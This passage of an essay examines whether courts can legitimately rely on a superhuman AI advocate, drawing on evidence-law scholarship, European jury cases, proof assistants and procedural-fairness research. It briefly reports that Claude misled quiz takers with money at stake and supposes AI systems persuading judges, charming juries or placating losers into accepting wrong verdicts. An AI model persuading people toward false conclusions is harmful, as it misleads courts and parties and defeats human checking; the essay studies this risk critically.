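Enoch and colleagues think other things matter besides accuracy. Courts sometimes exclude reliable evidence because the police obtained it illegally, and each party may have a right to argue its case even if that does not improve the result. So the factory could still object if the court had given it no chance to attack the hydrologist's method. Tribe gives such values more weight. He argues in *Trial by Mathematics* that courts should not generally use mathematical methods, even if they made trials significantly more accurate, because they would conflict too much with other important values.

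Ross (2022), in *The Foundations of Criminal Law Epistemology*, replies to Enoch and colleagues on criminal trials. Requiring jurors to rationally believe in a defendant's guilt, on top of the existing standard of proof, cannot increase false convictions. More guilty people will go free, though, and Ross grants that some of them will commit further crimes. He thinks the requirement is justified despite this because a conviction blames someone on society's behalf. A government may quarantine a person who has a 50 percent chance of carrying a deadly disease, but quarantine manages a risk without blaming anyone. On Ross's view, a guilty verdict is legitimate only if a reasonable member of society who considered the evidence could also judge the defendant culpable.

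A conviction based on an argument that no human can follow would seem to fail this test. It might pass if people had good reason to trust the source of the argument, as they trust a thermometer without knowing how it works. Brewer's coin example allows the same exception, since a method that is right in 36 of 40 tests is not arbitrary.

A practical problem with the accuracy-first view is that somebody has to know how accurate the tribunal is. The trusting jury had test results. A tribunal that follows the stronger advocate is right only as often as that advocate has the better case. If the richer party gets the stronger advocate and is in the right half the time, the tribunal is no more accurate than Brewer's coin.

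### Verdicts as statements about what happened

The law professor Charles Nesson argued in 1985 that the public should be able to accept a verdict as a statement about a past event, not just about the evidence. *Agent Orange Meets the Blue Bus* (Nesson, 1986) illustrates this with a well-known puzzle. Suppose a bus injures someone, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that the defendant runs 80 percent of the buses in the area. The defendant's bus probably caused the injury, but the same evidence would apply equally to every accident there with an unidentified bus, so many people would hesitate to say that the defendant did it.

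In 100 such accidents, a court that never held the company liable would be wrong 80 times, while one that always did would be wrong 20 times. The intuition against relying on statistics alone is stronger in criminal cases. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, describes another of Nesson's examples, in which 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard murder a guard while the other hides in a shed. A prisoner chosen at random is 96 percent likely to be guilty, yet people are reluctant to let a jury convict on that evidence alone.

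Nesson does not require jurors to understand the science. John Lilley emptied drums of the defoliant Agent Orange in Vietnam and later died of leukaemia. A judge ended his family's lawsuit before trial because no acceptable study of veterans had shown that the chemical caused such illnesses. Nesson thought the judge should have let a jury rely on a doctor who had reviewed Lilley's history and was confident of the cause. The doctor's opinion was about Lilley himself, so a jury could have based a finding about what happened to him on it.

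This standard is a poor defence against a superhuman advocate because it depends partly on how a conclusion sounds. A hydrologist who reports being right about 90 percent of past spills makes a strong case sound like the bus statistics, while a gifted storyteller can make a weak case sound like an account of what happened at the factory on a particular night. The public might therefore accept the charmed jury's verdict more readily than the trusting jury's.

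### Reasons borrowed from the winner

American courts have long tolerated judges who adopt findings drafted by the winning side. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a trial judge decided a sex discrimination suit for the plaintiff and then asked her lawyer to draft the findings. The U.S. Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt such drafts word for word, but said that the findings still count as the judge's own and that an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong.

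Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, would let AI go much further. If AI systems consistently wrote draft opinions that persuaded judges to adopt them, he thinks it would make sense to let the AI decide the cases. He would test an AI judge by its output. A panel of experts would compare its opinions with those of human judges, without knowing which were which. If the AI's opinion persuades the panel, Volokh reasons, the panel has concluded that the result is correct. (He would use a different test for findings of fact.)

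Volokh's test works if experts are much easier to persuade of right answers than of wrong ones. Nobody knows whether that is true when the advocate is superhuman. Claude misled many quiz takers who had money at stake. An AI system that could write a winning opinion for either side would pass the test whichever side it chose.

A judge can guard against this by asking both sides to draft an opinion, as some judges already do. If the two drafts seem equally convincing, neither gives the judge much reason to believe its conclusion, so the judge needs other grounds for choosing. But even a copied opinion is useful to the factory, because its lawyers can attack the written reasons on appeal and its experts can search them for errors.

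### Verdicts without reasons

A jury usually gives the loser no reasons to examine. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights considered how far a convicted person must be able to understand a verdict given without reasons. Richard Taxquet was one of eight defendants in a trial over the murder of a former government minister. After more than two months, the jury answered 32 questions, only four of which concerned Taxquet. Those four were brief, had the same wording as the questions about the other defendants, and mentioned no specific circumstances. The jury answered yes to all four. The indictment did not say what evidence the prosecution had against him, and he could appeal only on points of law.

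The Court held unanimously that the trial was unfair, because Taxquet could not tell which evidence had convinced the jury or what it thought his role had been. The Court did not require juries to give reasons, but it said the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. It listed safeguards that can help, including guidance from the judge, precise questions for the jury and a right of appeal. It contrasted Taxquet's trial with that of Maurice Papon, a French wartime official, whose jury had answered 768 questions.

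The same court found no violation in *Case of Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), where it thought the safeguards were adequate. Geneviève Lhermitte had killed her five children. Psychiatrists testified that she had been unable to control her actions, but the jury found her responsible and did not say why it disagreed. A jury in Europe may therefore reject the experts' view without giving reasons, if the rest of the proceedings make the verdict understandable.

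Precise questions could help in the pollution suit too, and American judges can already put them to civil juries. The judge could ask whether the solvent came from the northern factory, what year it reached the wells, and whether the factory's managers knew. The factory's owners would then learn which parts of the residents' case the jury had accepted, but not whether the jurors had understood them, since a jury that had merely been charmed would also answer yes to every question.

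The factory would also have trouble proving that an advocate had charmed the jury. With few exceptions, American federal courts do not let jurors testify about their deliberations to overturn a verdict. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court applied this rule even to jurors who had reportedly drunk alcohol and used cocaine during a fraud trial, so the losing side could not use a juror's testimony about being carried away by a speech.

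### What makes deference acceptable

The strongest reply to these worries is that courts already rely on work that jurors do not understand. Few jurors could analyse a DNA sample or rebuild a company's accounts from its ledgers, but juries convict people on both kinds of evidence. Juries also give no reasons in simple cases, where nobody doubts they followed the argument. Anyone who accepts those verdicts but rejects one based on an AI advocate's reasoning has to explain the difference.

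The difference cannot be difficulty, since all of this work is beyond most jurors. It is more likely to be whether anyone else has checked the work, whether anyone knows how often such work is wrong, and whether somebody answers for mistakes:

| | Can the other side repeat the work? | Does anyone know how often it is wrong? | Who answers for mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA analysis | Yes, if enough of the sample is left | Partly, from tests of laboratories | The analyst and the laboratory |
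| Accounting | Yes, from the same records | Rarely | The accountant, who can lose a licence |
| An AI advocate's argument for one case | Perhaps, with a comparable AI system | No | The lawyer, though seldom for an honest mistake in reasoning |

Deference has gone badly without these conditions, as when juries trusted the bite-mark evidence against Ray Krone. Courts already defer to experts, but not every case of deference is a good precedent.

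An advocate's argument also differs from a DNA test because the advocate's conclusion never varies. A DNA test sometimes clears the suspect, so a match is informative. The residents' advocate would say that the northern factory leaked the solvent whether or not it did. That statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a juror's odds. Only the content of the argument can justify changing them, and only if the juror or someone the juror has reason to trust can check it.

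An opponent provides some independent checking, which is more than bite-mark experts often faced. But an opponent may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the error. A court could reduce this problem by having experts with tested methods handle repeatable tasks, such as tracing a solvent to its source, and requiring the advocates to argue the rest in steps that the tribunal can follow. Some sound arguments would fail under this rule because they cannot be divided this way.

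### Why a proof is different

In mathematics, people can have good reason to accept an argument they do not understand. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. Part of the proof was a huge computer calculation. Twelve referees spent years checking the proof and reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote the whole proof in a formal language and in 2014 finished checking it with software called proof assistants.

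A proof assistant contains a small program that checks that each line of a proof follows from the axioms or from earlier lines by a permitted rule. The check is the same when an AI system writes the proof, and the author's eloquence or desire to win doesn't affect the result. Somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement means what people think it means, but this is usually far easier than following the proof.

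No such checker exists for legal arguments. The parties often dispute the premises, such as whether a witness lied or whether 60 wells are a fair sample. Terms like "reasonable care" have no complete definition, and judges develop their meaning as they decide cases. Most steps are also only probable, so a conclusion can be false even if every step was sensible.

Software can still check parts of a legal argument, such as whether a cited case exists, whether a quotation is accurate, and whether the hydrologist's arithmetic is right. These checks may help, since human judges did best in debates where software had verified the quotations. But a brief could pass them all and still leave out a document that would have changed the result.

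### What makes losers accept a verdict

The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have argued that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily if they think the procedure was fair. Researchers have focused mostly on whether people could give their side, and whether the authority was consistent and treated them with respect. In 1990 Allan Lind and colleagues published interviews with people whose injury suits in three American state courts had ended in a trial, arbitration or a settlement. Those who had been through a trial or arbitration tended to think the procedure was fairer than those who had settled did, although a settlement is usually quicker and gives the parties more control over the result.

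Later experiments suggest that the outcome affects people's acceptance of a decision more than the procedure does. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 28 experiments on policy decisions. In one, participants imagined that their municipality was deciding whether to ban religious symbols in schools. The researchers varied who made the decision and whether it matched what the participant wanted. Across the experiments, whether people liked the decision was by far the strongest influence on their willingness to accept it.

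Procedure may matter more in court than in setting school policy, because a verdict concerns particular people while a school policy affects a whole town. Research on procedural fairness has produced less evidence on whether procedure affects acceptance than the size of the field suggests. When Esaiasson and colleagues surveyed 500 articles from the field in 2009, they found only three experiments that had varied the procedure and measured whether people accepted the decision.

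Losers' acceptance of verdicts would not make those verdicts legitimate, even if fair treatment makes losers more willing to accept them. In another 1990 study, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a work target only after the experimenter had set it. These students could not change the target, but they still thought the procedure was fairer than students who had no say did. Robert MacCoun, whom Esaiasson and colleagues cite, warns that the desire for fair procedures leaves people "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation".

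A court could exploit it without meaning to. Suppose an AI system listened patiently to the factory's owner for an hour, then wrote a courteous letter explaining why each of the owner's points had failed. The owner might accept the verdict even if it was wrong and the southern factory had leaked the solvent. But a guilty defendant may refuse to accept a correct verdict that twelve jurors fully understood.
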